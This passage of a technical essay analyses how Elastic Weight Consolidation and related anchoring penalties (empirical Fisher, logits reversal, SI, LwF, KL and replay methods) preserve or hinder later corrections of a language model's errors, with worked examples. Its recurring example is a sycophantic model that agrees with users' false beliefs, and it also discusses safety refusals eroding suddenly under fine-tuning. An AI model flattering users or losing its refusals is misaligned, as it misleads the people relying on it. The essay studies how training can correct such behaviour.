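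Suppose a parameter raises a model's confidence on every question. If the model is 99% confident and right 99% of the time, the average slope is zero and the variance is 0.0099. If it is right only 80% of the time at the same confidence, the average slope is −0.19 and the variance is 0.16. The ordinary empirical Fisher gives the parameter about 20 times as much weight in the overconfident model as in the calibrated one. When gradients are averaged over batches of 128 before squaring, the ratio is about 480. The batched version therefore gives especially high weight to a parameter whose adjustment would correct the overconfidence.

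This effect disappears if the model has just finished training on the same labels, because the average slope of a loss is zero at its minimum. It matters when the labels come from elsewhere, such as when a developer assembles questions with carefully verified answers after preference training has made the model overconfident. If the weights are computed from those labels, the penalty holds the model's errors in place more firmly when the labels expose them better.

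### Disagreement is not always error

An example's large contribution to the empirical Fisher shows only that the model disagrees with the label, and the label may be wrong. Wiest trained small networks on 512 points in two classes after flipping 5% of the labels at random. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the total weight in the empirical Fisher, and the squared slope for each was on average about 81 times that of a clean example. Slopes that large mean the networks had mostly not learned the false labels, so much of the weight came from examples they classified correctly.

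Such misplaced weight does harm on a larger scale. Wiest flipped a quarter of the training labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested the networks on clean labels after a series of tasks. The accuracy of EWC with the empirical Fisher fell from 56.2% to 27.7%. Bad labels would hurt any method, but accuracy with an alternative penalty that Wiest proposes fell only from 59.8% to 53.2%, which suggests that the Fisher weights caused much of EWC's drop.

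Wiest's alternative divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the slope at the model's output. In the yes/no example, this turns both 0.0001 and 0.9801 into 1, though in practice a small constant in the denominator makes the two slightly unequal. The penalty then protects confident errors and confident correct answers about equally again, and no longer favours uncertain answers. The alternative improved on EWC by 2 percentage points on ImageNet-R but made no clear difference on the language tasks.

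Peire and colleagues describe a similar danger with self-reported labels. They trained networks to recognise emotions from electrical recordings of the brain, where the label is often the subject's own report. Noise in such data increases the variance of the gradient, so the penalty can give more weight to parameters that respond to noise than to those that matter. In their tests, EWC and two related methods reduced forgetting of earlier subjects but did not significantly improve predictions for new ones.

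### Reversing the logits

The same imbalance means that the empirical Fisher gives almost no weight to confident answers that match their labels. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify this effect, which they call gradient vanishing, as a main reason EWC performs poorly. A well-trained network is confident and correct on most of its old examples, so the measurements EWC uses to decide what to protect are close to zero. The true Fisher also shrinks as confidence grows, but more slowly. At 99.9% confidence it is about 0.001, while the empirical contribution of a correct answer is 0.000001.

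Liu and Chang also examine Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a method related to EWC that needs no labels. MAS gives a parameter a high weight if changing it has a large effect on the overall size of the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each answer before converting them into probabilities. This avoids vanishing weights, but a large negative logit counts as much as a large positive one. The parameters behind an answer with a large negative logit can therefore get high weights, even though modest changes to them would barely affect any probability. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection.

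MAS uses no labels, so it cannot favour right answers over wrong ones, but it treats confidence differently from the true Fisher. Peire and colleagues describe a common version that uses the squared size of the output. If the output is the log odds in the yes/no example, the weight is 9.2 at 99% confidence and zero at 50%, so confident behaviour gets the most protection. This difference between MAS and the Fisher may be smaller in whole networks. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) presents evidence that MAS weights approximate the square root of the Fisher weights.

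Liu and Chang correct EWC's weights by reversing the sign of every logit in the weight calculation, and they change nothing else. The most likely answer then gets the lowest probability, so a confident correct prediction produces a large slope instead of a tiny one. They call the method EWC-DR, for "done right".

In one test, a network learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then ten more tasks of five classes each. Its final accuracy was 11.5% with EWC, 29.1% with MAS and 44.9% with EWC-DR. On larger photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, with the same schedule, the accuracies were 5.8%, 13.7% and 58.9%. A model that answers questions about images also forgot less with EWC-DR than with EWC. After four tasks, its accuracy on the second task was 66.5% with EWC-DR and 52.1% with EWC.

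These gains are large, but the baseline is weak. Liu and Chang built their image-classification tests on PyCIL, one of the libraries that use the batched empirical Fisher, and did not compare their method with the exact Fisher. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a crude estimate. The gains also vary between settings: in Wiest's tests, EWC-DR did much better than EWC at outlining objects in photographs but slightly worse on ImageNet-R (56.9% against 59.8%).

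### Which answers the reversal favours

With only two possible answers, the reversal has a simple consequence for errors. Let $z_c$ be the logit of the labelled answer, $z_k$ that of the other answer, and $p_c$ and $p_k$ their ordinary probabilities. After the reversal, the probability of the labelled answer is

$$\tilde p_c = \frac{e^{-z_c}}{e^{-z_c} + e^{-z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_k} + e^{z_c}} = p_k = 1 - p_c$$

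The two answers have simply swapped probabilities. The contribution to the weight is the square of one minus this number:

$$(1 - \tilde p_c)^2 = p_c^2$$

An example therefore counts in proportion to the squared probability that the model gave to the labelled answer. At 99% confidence, the contribution is 0.9801 if the model agrees with the label and 0.0001 if it disagrees. The empirical Fisher reverses these values. If the labels are true, the penalty holds correct answers at this confidence about 9,800 times as firmly as errors, and leaves the errors almost free to change. This result follows from Liu and Chang's equations, but they do not claim it. They aimed to reduce forgetting and measured accuracy on old and new tasks, not how long particular mistakes survived. Other methods deliberately use correctness to decide what to preserve.

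The preference mostly disappears when there are many possible answers. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives 99% to one class and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the others. Reversing the logits makes the favourite extremely unlikely and gives each of the other 99 classes about 1%. If the favourite is the labelled class, the squared slopes for all the logits add up to 1.01. If the label is one of the other classes, they add up to 0.99, so an error contributes almost as much in total as a correct answer.

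The logit that receives the weight does change. In both cases, nearly all of the weight goes to the labelled class. For an error, the penalty therefore does little to stop the network's final layer from lowering the wrong answer's score, but it resists raising the right answer's score. The distinction is less clear in earlier layers, because they serve many classes at once. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of pieces of text at each step, so it is more like the classifier with 100 classes than the yes/no example. Logits reversal alone is unlikely to release its errors.

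### When the labels reward flattery

So far, the comparison of right and wrong answers has assumed true labels. For much of what a language model does, the label records what a rater preferred or what a writer of example answers chose to say. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with a probability of 99% instead of correcting the user. The weights for this flattering answer depend on which reply the raters preferred:

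| | Raters preferred agreement | Raters preferred correction |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Logits reversal, two answers | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |

If the raters rewarded flattery, logits reversal treats the flattering answer as correct and protects it strongly. It would also leave an equally confident honest answer to a similar question almost unprotected, because that answer contradicts the label.

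The empirical Fisher gives low weight to flattery that raters approved, as it does to any confident behaviour that fits its labels. This low weight does not safeguard against sycophancy, because it rises about 9,800-fold if the developer discovers the problem and relabels the conversations honestly before computing the Fisher. The new labels would be better training data, but EWC would use them to preserve the old behaviour.

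How far a developer can check the labels depends on the subject. The developer can check labels about how traffic lights detect cars against an engineering manual, but for a question such as whether to leave a job, the raters' approval may be the only label available.

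## What the penalty does to a later correction

How much of a correction the model learns depends on the Fisher weight, the penalty strength λ and how strongly the new training data favour the change. For a single parameter, one formula combines these three quantities, and it is the same whether the change removes an error or introduces one.

### How far a penalised parameter moves

Suppose the new data alone would move a parameter by a distance $d$ from its reference value. Near its lowest point a smooth loss is roughly a parabola, and its curvature $h$ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. If the parameter actually moves a distance $u$, training with the EWC penalty minimises

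$$\frac{h}{2}(u-d)^2 + \frac{\lambda F}{2}\,u^2$$

The slope is zero at the minimum, so $h(u-d) + \lambda F u = 0$, which gives

$$u = d \cdot \frac{h}{h + \lambda F}$$

The parameter moves halfway if $\lambda F$ equals $h$, and a tenth of the way if $\lambda F$ is nine times $h$. This fraction does not depend on the size or direction of $d$, so the penalty reduces drift and correction by the same proportion.

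For many parameters, matrices replace the single numbers and the result becomes $\mathbf{u} = (H + \lambda F)^{-1} H\,\mathbf{d}$. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) use the version of this update in which the penalty is equally stiff for every parameter in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*. They note that the model fits only the new task as λ approaches zero, and that the new task has negligible influence when λ is very large.

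Training approaches this balance gradually. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that every training step under such a penalty averages the parameter's current value with its reference value, then adds the usual step down the new loss. A larger λF gives the reference value more weight in this average. The two values start out identical, so the penalty has no effect on the first step and grows as the parameter moves away. A short fine-tuning run can therefore end before the penalty has done much to preserve good behaviour or block a correction. The formula applies to runs long enough to settle.

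### A flattering model and an honest one

Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 80% of the time, and a developer fine-tunes it, with an EWC penalty, on conversations in which only 20% of the example answers agree. The model's one parameter is the log odds of agreeing, which would have to fall from 1.39 to −1.39 to match the new data, so $d$ is −2.77. The true Fisher is 0.16 at 80%, as in the medicines example, and the same at 20%. The curvature of the new log loss at its lowest point is also 0.16.

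With λ = 1, the log odds move half the distance and stop at zero, so the model still agrees with half of the false beliefs. With λ = 4, they move a fifth of the distance, and agreement falls only to about 70%.

The penalty has the same effect on an honest model that agrees 20% of the time when later data, from raters who like agreement, favour 80%. The distance is again 2.77, in the opposite direction, and $F$ and $h$ are unchanged. With λ = 1 the honest model drifts to 50% agreement, the same rate the flattering model reached. With λ = 4 it drifts to about 30%. A penalty strong enough to limit the honest model's drift therefore limits the flattering model's correction by the same amount.

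This indifference has been known almost as long as the method. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) observed in *Progress & Compress* that EWC protects a game-playing network's choice of actions "regardless of the reward scheme of the task". They were concerned with giving each game equal protection, but the observation also applies to a network that plays badly.

λ has a natural interpretation in the Bayesian derivation of EWC. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) shows that the derivation multiplies the Fisher weight by the number of old training examples, and that Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced this number with an adjustable one. If the new loss is an average over examples, the Bayesian λ is the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. With 10,000 old conversations and 1,000 corrected ones, λ is 10, the log odds move one eleventh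 of the way to their value in the corrected data, and agreement falls from 80% to 76%. Training on all 11,000 conversations together would give 74.5%. The penalty thus stands in for the old data, as its designers intended, but here the old data were flattering.

A correction can also be weak because few of the new examples are relevant to it. If only one in ten of the new conversations contains a false belief, $h$ falls to 0.016, and even λ = 1 leaves agreement at 76%.

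### An overconfident model

Miscalibration doesn't have the symmetry of the 80/20 example, because the Fisher weight changes with confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answers to a class of questions but gets only 75% of them right. Recalibrating it means lowering the log odds by 1.85, which adds 0.144 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and reduces the log loss on those questions by 0.225 nats. Under an exact KL penalty with λ = 1, full recalibration would therefore lower the total loss, although partial recalibration would lower it more.

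The true Fisher is 0.0475 at 95% confidence and 0.1875 at 75%. Per unit of log odds, the penalty therefore holds the overconfident model about a quarter as firmly as it would hold a calibrated one. The table compares this correction with the reverse case, in which later data push a calibrated model from 75% to 95%, and also includes the sycophancy example. The "exact" columns keep the EWC penalty but use the actual log loss for the new data instead of a parabola.

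| Start → target | λ = 1, formula | λ = 1, exact | λ = 4, formula | λ = 4, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, 80% → 20% | 50% | 45% | 70% | 66% |
| Honest, 20% → 80% | 50% | 55% | 30% | 34% |
| Overconfident, 95% → 75% | 81% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Calibrated, 75% → 95% | 81% | 84% | 77% | 79% |

With λ = 1 in the formula, the overconfident model moves 80% of the way to its target in log odds, and the calibrated model only 20%. Part of this gap comes from the new data, since a target of 95% also has a lower curvature. If $h$ were 0.1 in both cases, the figures would be 68% and 35%.

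The penalty protects the error less than good behaviour here, so "errors are protected as firmly as good behaviour" is too strong. The protection is weaker because the model's confidence is high, not because the model is in error. A model that says 55% and is right 75% of the time has a Fisher weight of 0.2475, so the penalty holds its underconfidence more firmly than it would hold the calibrated state. In models that are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, like those Michael and colleagues tested, the overconfidence would be easier to correct than the underconfidence.

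The advantage can also disappear if the developer computes the weights from labels. When the labels are right 75% of the time, the empirical Fisher of the overconfident model is 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² ≈ 0.228, nearly five times its true Fisher. The calibrated model's empirical and true Fisher are both 0.1875, so the label-based penalty holds the overconfident model slightly more firmly than the calibrated one.

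In a real network, the Fisher weight of a parameter is $p(1-p)$ times the square of the rate at which the parameter changes the log odds, and that rate may be higher when the network has become very confident. Schwarz and colleagues reported that EWC favours more deterministic behaviour, because small parameter changes alter the outputs more when behaviour is more deterministic. This is the opposite of what the log-odds example alone would suggest. They responded by rescaling each task's Fisher weights to a common size. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger for overconfidence in a language model.

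### Parameters that serve two behaviours

The parameters that make a language model sycophantic also affect its other behaviours. Those that make it agree with a user's false belief may also help it break bad news kindly, and the Fisher weight of such a parameter reflects both behaviours.

Suppose a model is flattering in 80% of its replies to false beliefs and tactful in 80% of its replies to people in distress, and a parameter raises the log odds of both behaviours equally. If the model has no other parameters, training cannot reduce the flattery without reducing the tact by the same amount. With λ = 1 and reference data split evenly between the two kinds of conversation, the parameter's Fisher weight is 0.16, and a correction that aims at 20% flattery takes both behaviours to 50%.

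Now add a second parameter that affects only flattery. Half of the reference conversations respond to it, so its Fisher weight is 0.08. Training can use either parameter, and the penalty makes the second one cheaper to move:

| Training | Flattery | Tact |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 80% | 80% |
| No penalty | 20% | 50% |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 33% | 67% |
| EWC, λ = 4 | 55% | 73% |
| Full Fisher matrix, λ = 1 | 39% | 80% |

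This case is the most favourable to a weighted penalty. Without one, training moves both parameters equally and tact suffers. EWC puts two thirds of the movement in the parameter that affects only flattery, which preserves some tact but leaves the correction incomplete. The full Fisher matrix does better still, because it represents the fact that both parameters change flattery while only one changes tact. But none of these penalties reduces flattery to the target, because flattery is one of the behaviours they protect.

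Experiments suggest that warmth and flattery share parts of a model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping their content, and fine-tuned five models on them. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, with one exception, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates.

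Training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style did no such damage. Error rates in the two models trained this way changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. These results don't identify the parameters involved, and the warm rewrites may have carried hints of agreement despite the instruction to preserve content. Even so, if training for warmth increases flattery, a penalty that preserves warmth will probably preserve some flattery too. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more discouraging, which is consistent with a link between warmth and flattery.

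### What the reference data leave out

For a parameter with no effect on the reference data, the Fisher weight is zero and the formula gives $u = d$, so the parameter moves as far on the new data as it would without the penalty, whether the behaviour it affects is good or bad.

A developer can exploit this by using reference data that omits the behaviour to be corrected. In the two-parameter example, computing the weights on tactful conversations alone gives the shared parameter a weight of 0.16 and the flattery-only parameter a weight of zero. The correction then changes only the second parameter, and the model ends up at 20% flattery and 80% tact.

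*Act on What You See* (2026), a study of robots that navigate among people, uses the reference data in a similar way. The first stage of training teaches the robot's model socially acceptable movement. The second teaches it to slow down or stop in situations that would lead to a collision. During the second stage, an EWC penalty protects what the model learned in the first. The penalty's Fisher weights come only from safe video frames, so behaviour in dangerous frames, which the second stage is meant to change, adds nothing to them.

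This works only as far as the two behaviours depend on different parameters. If they depend only on the shared parameter, leaving flattery out of the reference data changes nothing, because the tactful conversations alone give that parameter a weight of 0.16 and both behaviours still end up at 50%. Making a robot brake harder near people will also involve some of the parameters that control how it moves when nobody is in danger.

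Omissions from the reference data are rarely so deliberate. A penalty that used the refusal-based weights from *When Safety Routing Breaks* would not protect honesty under pressure, except in the parameters that honesty shares with refusal. Reference data made of single factual questions could also miss this behavior. Some of the models that Tang and colleagues tested stayed truthful for many turns before giving way, and single questions show neither the resistance nor the eventual failure. Later training could then improve or ruin the model's behavior in long arguments with little effect on the penalty.

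### Several updates in a row

Companies update their models repeatedly, so a correction that is half finished after one round of training might succeed over several. That depends on what happens to the anchor between rounds.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping a penalty for every earlier task, each centred on the parameters at the end of that task. *Three types of incremental learning* also defines EWC this way, with one λ for the whole sum. Huszár argued that keeping all these penalties counts the early data twice. The parameters after task B already reflect the penalty that tied them to task A, so a new penalty centred on them also preserves task A. Keeping the original penalty for A as well biases the network towards whatever it learned first.

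Huszár's alternative uses a single penalty centred on the latest parameters and weighted by the sum of the Fisher weights from all tasks so far. Another option is to replace both the anchor and the weights each time. The table shows how the three schemes affect the flattering model if the developer repeats the correction with equally good data, λ = 1 and Fisher weights fixed at 0.16 per round.

| Agreement with false beliefs after | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 10 updates |
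|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate penalty for every earlier round | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One penalty at the latest parameters, summed weights | 50% | 39% | 33% | 24% |
| Fresh anchor and fresh weights each time | 50% | 33% | 26% | 20% |

Under separate penalties, repeating the correction doesn't move the model any further. After the first update, the new data and the original anchor balance at 50%, and the second anchor is placed at that point, where it holds the model. The formula gives this result for any λ, as long as the target implied by the data stays the same. With Huszár's single penalty, the correction continues, but each update covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance: a half, then a third, then a quarter. With fresh anchors, each update halves the remaining distance.

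Huszár notes that a developer can offset the bias towards early tasks by giving later ones a larger λ, and that automatic tuning may hide the bias completely. The note also describes a corrected form of the separate penalties, which shifts their centres to avoid the double counting. With this form, a developer can revisit a dataset by dropping its penalty and treating the data as new. A developer who discovers that one round of training data taught the model to flatter could therefore remove that round's penalty and keep the rest. Removing a whole penalty is imprecise, because the model usually learned useful things from the same data.

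Schwarz and colleagues kept the single penalty but added gradual forgetting. Before each update, they multiply the accumulated penalty weights by a number γ just below one, so that older tasks count for less. They say this helps when the network never properly learned an older task, which comes close to treating forgetting as a form of correction. But the fading depends only on a task's age. With γ = 0.95, the value they used for a series of 50 alphabets, the accumulated penalty levels off at 19 times the weight of a single round. Each further update to the flattering model would then cover a twentieth of the remaining distance.

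Accumulated weights can also hinder learning that doesn't contradict anything the network learned earlier. On a series of unrelated Atari games, Schwarz and colleagues found that a network protected by EWC scored only about half as much on a new game as a network trained on that game alone. Plain fine-tuning after one earlier game reached 117% of the single-game score. The EWC network's deficit appeared after one earlier game and grew little with more games. On a series of similar mazes, the EWC network benefited from earlier learning, so the effect depends on how much the tasks have in common.

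In mathematical results on long series of tasks, stronger penalties often do better, for reasons that don't apply to corrections. Karpel and colleagues studied linear regression with noisy labels and proved that the best fixed λ grows as $T/\ln T$, almost in proportion to the number of tasks $T$. A strong anchor helps because it averages out the noise. But if the true target varies from task to task, the error under any fixed λ eventually rises as tasks accumulate. Their measure of error also averages over all tasks so far, so a target that a developer has since rejected counts as much as its replacement.

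Levinstein, Attia and colleagues proved in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) that raising λ from task to task gives the best possible worst-case rate of learning. They assumed that a single setting of the parameters fits every task, so no task contradicts an earlier one and there is nothing to correct.

### Loosening the penalty

A developer can still correct an error that EWC has preserved by lowering λ, collecting more data or resetting the anchor. These methods differ in what else they change.

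Lowering λ also weakens the protection of good behaviour. Under the formula, bringing the flattering model down to 30% agreement in one update requires a λ of about 0.24. At that setting, an honest model exposed to flattering data would drift from 20% to 70% agreement.

Developers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best overall score. This makes the problem worse if the score rewards matching the old model's answers or the old labels, because the search will then favour a λ that preserves their errors. Testing the old behaviour against an independent standard would reveal the trade-off, although no single value of λ can remove it.

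λ also has a practical upper limit. Lubana and colleagues found that training becomes unstable if the product of the learning rate, λ and a parameter's weight exceeds one, because each step then overshoots the reference value. In a network with 1.2 million parameters, five such parameters were enough to destabilise EWC. Capping the largest weights prevented the instability.

A better remedy is to give more weight to honest replies to false beliefs, which raises $h$ for that behaviour and leaves the penalty on other behaviours unchanged. At λ = 4, reducing agreement to 30% takes about 17 times the original weight on those examples. This is a large increase, but it is feasible for a known fault with a good supply of corrected answers. The developer must already have found the fault and judged what the right answers are. That judgment enters training only through the new data, and the penalty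 works against it. Where flattery and tact share parameters, the extra weight also puts more pressure on tact.

Unlike a strong old anchor, a fresh one lets corrections accumulate, as the last row of the table on repeated updates shows, but it also lets drift accumulate. If bad data move an honest model from 20% agreement to 50%, an anchor reset at that point will preserve the 50%. Three such rounds raise agreement to 74%.

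### When the changes are large

Because EWC keeps the Fisher weights it started with, its penalty is inaccurate for large changes, sometimes in favour of the correction. Taking the flattering model from 80% to 20% gives a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, while the EWC penalty at λ = 1 is 0.61. Recalibrating the overconfident model from 95% confidence to 75% gives a divergence of 0.144 nats and a penalty of 0.081. The opposite change gives a divergence of 0.225 and a penalty of 0.319. With the true Fisher, EWC therefore makes overconfidence easier to remove and harder to acquire than an exact KL penalty would. The reverse holds for underconfidence, since the EWC penalty for moving from 55% to 75% is larger than the actual divergence.

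In a network with billions of parameters, the directions that matter can change as well as the weights. Springer and colleagues set out a case in which this leads to sudden failures, and call it the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

1. A few directions in parameter space carry nearly all of the Fisher information for a behaviour such as refusing.
2. The first steps of fine-tuning barely move the model in those directions.
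3. The slope of the new loss turns as the model moves, and this bends the path of training into the sensitive directions.

Under these conditions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions at first grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The divergence grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time, and training twice as long increases it at least 16-fold. A behaviour can therefore look safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly. Springer and colleagues' main experiments support the first condition and test how well an update's overlap with the sensitive directions predicts harm, but they do not directly measure the fourth-power growth.

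The theorem is about fine-tuning without a penalty, so it doesn't show that EWC fails. A defence that only checks the first step would miss the later bend, whereas EWC penalises movement in a direction with a high Fisher weight as soon as it begins. EWC's weakness is that these weights are fixed. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, as Springer and colleagues argue, a direction that had a low weight at the start can become very important, and EWC would barely penalise movement along it.

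The fourth-power law also depends on the assumption that the reference model's answers are ideal. If the model has an error that moving in the sensitive directions could correct, quality changes in proportion to the distance moved, and so with the square of training time. Early in training, this effect is larger than the fourth-power one, and it can be an improvement or a further decline, depending on which way the path bends. The same bend that erodes refusals might begin to undo sycophancy in another model, and EWC would resist both changes to the extent that the old Fisher weights still cover those directions.

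## Other anchors: parameters, outputs and labelled examples

EWC is one of many ways to anchor a model. Some penalties hold the parameters in place without Fisher weights, and others act directly on the outputs. Other methods store old examples with their correct answers. How an anchor affects an error depends on what it holds constant and whether its calculation uses a correct answer.

### Distance between parameters

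The simplest anchor, L2 anchoring, gives every parameter the same weight:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) recommended this penalty as the standard baseline for adapting an image network to a new task. Developers commonly penalise distance from zero instead, which pulls parameters away from the values that encode what the network has learned.

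L2 anchoring uses neither outputs nor labels, so it protects an error according to how far the parameters must move to remove it. With $\alpha$ = 0.16, it resists correcting the flattering model exactly as EWC does at λ = 1. But unlike EWC, it does not reduce the penalty for confident answers, which have low Fisher weight. The model that is 95% confident and 75% accurate would move only 54% of the way to its target in log odds, compared with 80% under EWC.

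Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, introduced, does use labels. It gives each parameter credit for lowering the loss while the model learns the old task. At each training step, a parameter changes the loss by about its slope $g_i$ times its movement $\Delta\theta_i$. SI adds up these contributions and divides by the square of the total distance moved:

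$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t), \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\theta_i^* - \theta_i^0)^2 + \xi}$$

Here $\theta_i^0$ is the parameter's value before the old task, and the small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty during later training is $c\sum_i \Omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$, where $c$ is its strength. A parameter that never moved during the old task gets no weight, even if the outputs depend on it heavily. SI can therefore leave behaviour from earlier training unprotected, whether good or faulty.

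The labels determine where training ends and how heavily the penalty weights each parameter, but they don't make the penalty favour correct behaviour. Zenke and colleagues designed the penalty as a parabola with its minimum at the final parameters, so that minimum includes any error that survived training. Suppose a one-parameter model starts out agreeing with false beliefs 50% of the time, and 80% of the training replies agree with them. The loss falls by 0.193 nats as the log odds of agreement rise by 1.39, which gives a weight of 0.10. If 80% of the replies had corrected the user instead, the log odds would have fallen by 1.39 and the weight would have been the same.

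Credit can also be negative, when a parameter's movement raised the loss. Benzing notes that SI's code sets such values to zero. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) explains that this prevents a new task from reducing the penalty carried over from earlier ones, which means the labels can only add protection.

The credit SI gives parameters for lowering the loss seems to matter little in practice. SI estimates a parameter's slope from the same small batch of data that determines its movement. Random noise in the slope therefore also affects the movement, and the product of the two includes the square of the noise, which is always positive. Benzing found that SI worked as well with this noise term alone as in its normal form, and somewhat worse without it. The resulting weights approximate the square root of the Fisher weights, as those of Memory Aware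 Synapses do. If a confident error and a confident correct answer each had its own parameter, the square root would shrink the gap between their empirical Fisher weights from 9,800-fold to 99-fold.

### Matching the old model's answers

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) anchors the outputs and lets the parameters move freely. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, run the old network on the images for the new task and record its probabilities for the old task's classes. Training then minimises

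$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\Big[\sum_j r'_j(x)\,\log p'_j(x)\Big]$$

where $r'_j$ and $p'_j$ are the recorded and current probabilities of class $j$, after a step that takes the square root of each probability and rescales them to add up to one. This step turns 99% and 1% into about 91% and 9%, so that unlikely classes count for more. The method requires no old data, and no correct answers to the old task. Li and Hoiem point out that a network whose outputs are all unchanged has the same accuracy on the old task as before. A perfect match therefore rules out improvement as well as decline.

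In their networks, the old and new tasks have separate output layers, so the recorded answers don't directly contradict the new labels. A language model uses one output for everything. If the new data correct a false belief, the old model's recorded answer to the same prompt is the flattering one, and training aims at both answers. Leaving out the square-root step, the loss is lowest at

$$p = \frac{q + \lambda_o\, r}{1 + \lambda_o}$$

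where $q$ is the share of new replies that agree with the user and $r$ is the old model's probability of agreeing. With $q$ = 20% and $r$ = 80%, agreement settles at 50% for $\lambda_o$ = 1 and 68% for $\lambda_o$ = 4. The effect is the same as adding the old model's answers to the training data. Alssum and colleagues adapted LwF to language models by matching the last layer of internal values instead of the probabilities, which also involves no correct answers.

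### The KL penalty

Developers of language models more often penalise the KL divergence from the reference model directly. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, write the loss for fine-tuning as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

with $\beta$ as the penalty strength. They observe that the penalty pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour whether the change was harmful or beneficial.

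In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward $r(x,y)$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted $\beta \log\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\big)$ from the reward for each answer. They did this to keep the answers varied and coherent, and to keep the model in the range where the reward is valid. A learned reward can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on, so an anchor also guards against errors in the reward. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) states that removing the penalty is often unwise, although the penalty limits how far the model can improve.

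The best distribution under this objective has a simple form, which *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses in a proof:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training starts from the old model's odds, and only the reward shifts them. If honest replies earn one point more than flattering ones and $\beta$ = 1, the odds of flattery fall from 4 to 1.5, so the model that flattered 80% of the time now does so 60% of the time. If flattering replies earn one point more, the honest model's rate of flattery rises from 20% to 40%. The penalty again restrains drift and correction equally, and any judgement about which behaviour is better has to come from the reward.

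The more confident the model is in an error, the larger the reward gap needed to remove it. Reducing flattery to 20% takes a gap of 2.8β if it starts at 80%, and 6β if it starts at 99%. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the optimum under a KL penalty always falls short of full correctness if the reference model is imperfect. But the shortfall can be negligible. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 reduces flattery from 80% to 0.02%.

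Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found that the penalty preserved errors in a small model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits. When they trained it on eight digits, most of its failures came from a few steps where it processed the number as if it were shorter. Under a standard KL penalty, its probability of getting these steps right often fell back to where it had started. They multiplied the penalty at each step by the old model's certainty, which weakened the penalty where that model had been unsure. With two possible answers, this multiplier is 0 at 50% confidence, 0.28 at 80% and 0.92 at 99%. This makes hesitant errors easier to correct but still preserves confident ones, and Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not deal with overconfidence.

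Interest in staying close to the reference model has grown since *RL's Razor* (2025) reported that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, determines how much a model forgets. The paper recommends judging training methods partly by how small they keep this divergence. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, so a model that stops repeating a falsehood counts as having forgotten something.

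### Stored raw outputs

Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps a small memory $M$ of old inputs, each with the logits $z$ that the network produced for it. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, add the squared difference between the stored logits and the current ones, $h_\theta(x)$, to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z) \sim M}\big[\lVert z - h_\theta(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

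The version that Alssum and colleagues used to protect refusals stores the prompt, the correct refusal and the logits, but its loss uses only the prompt and the logits.

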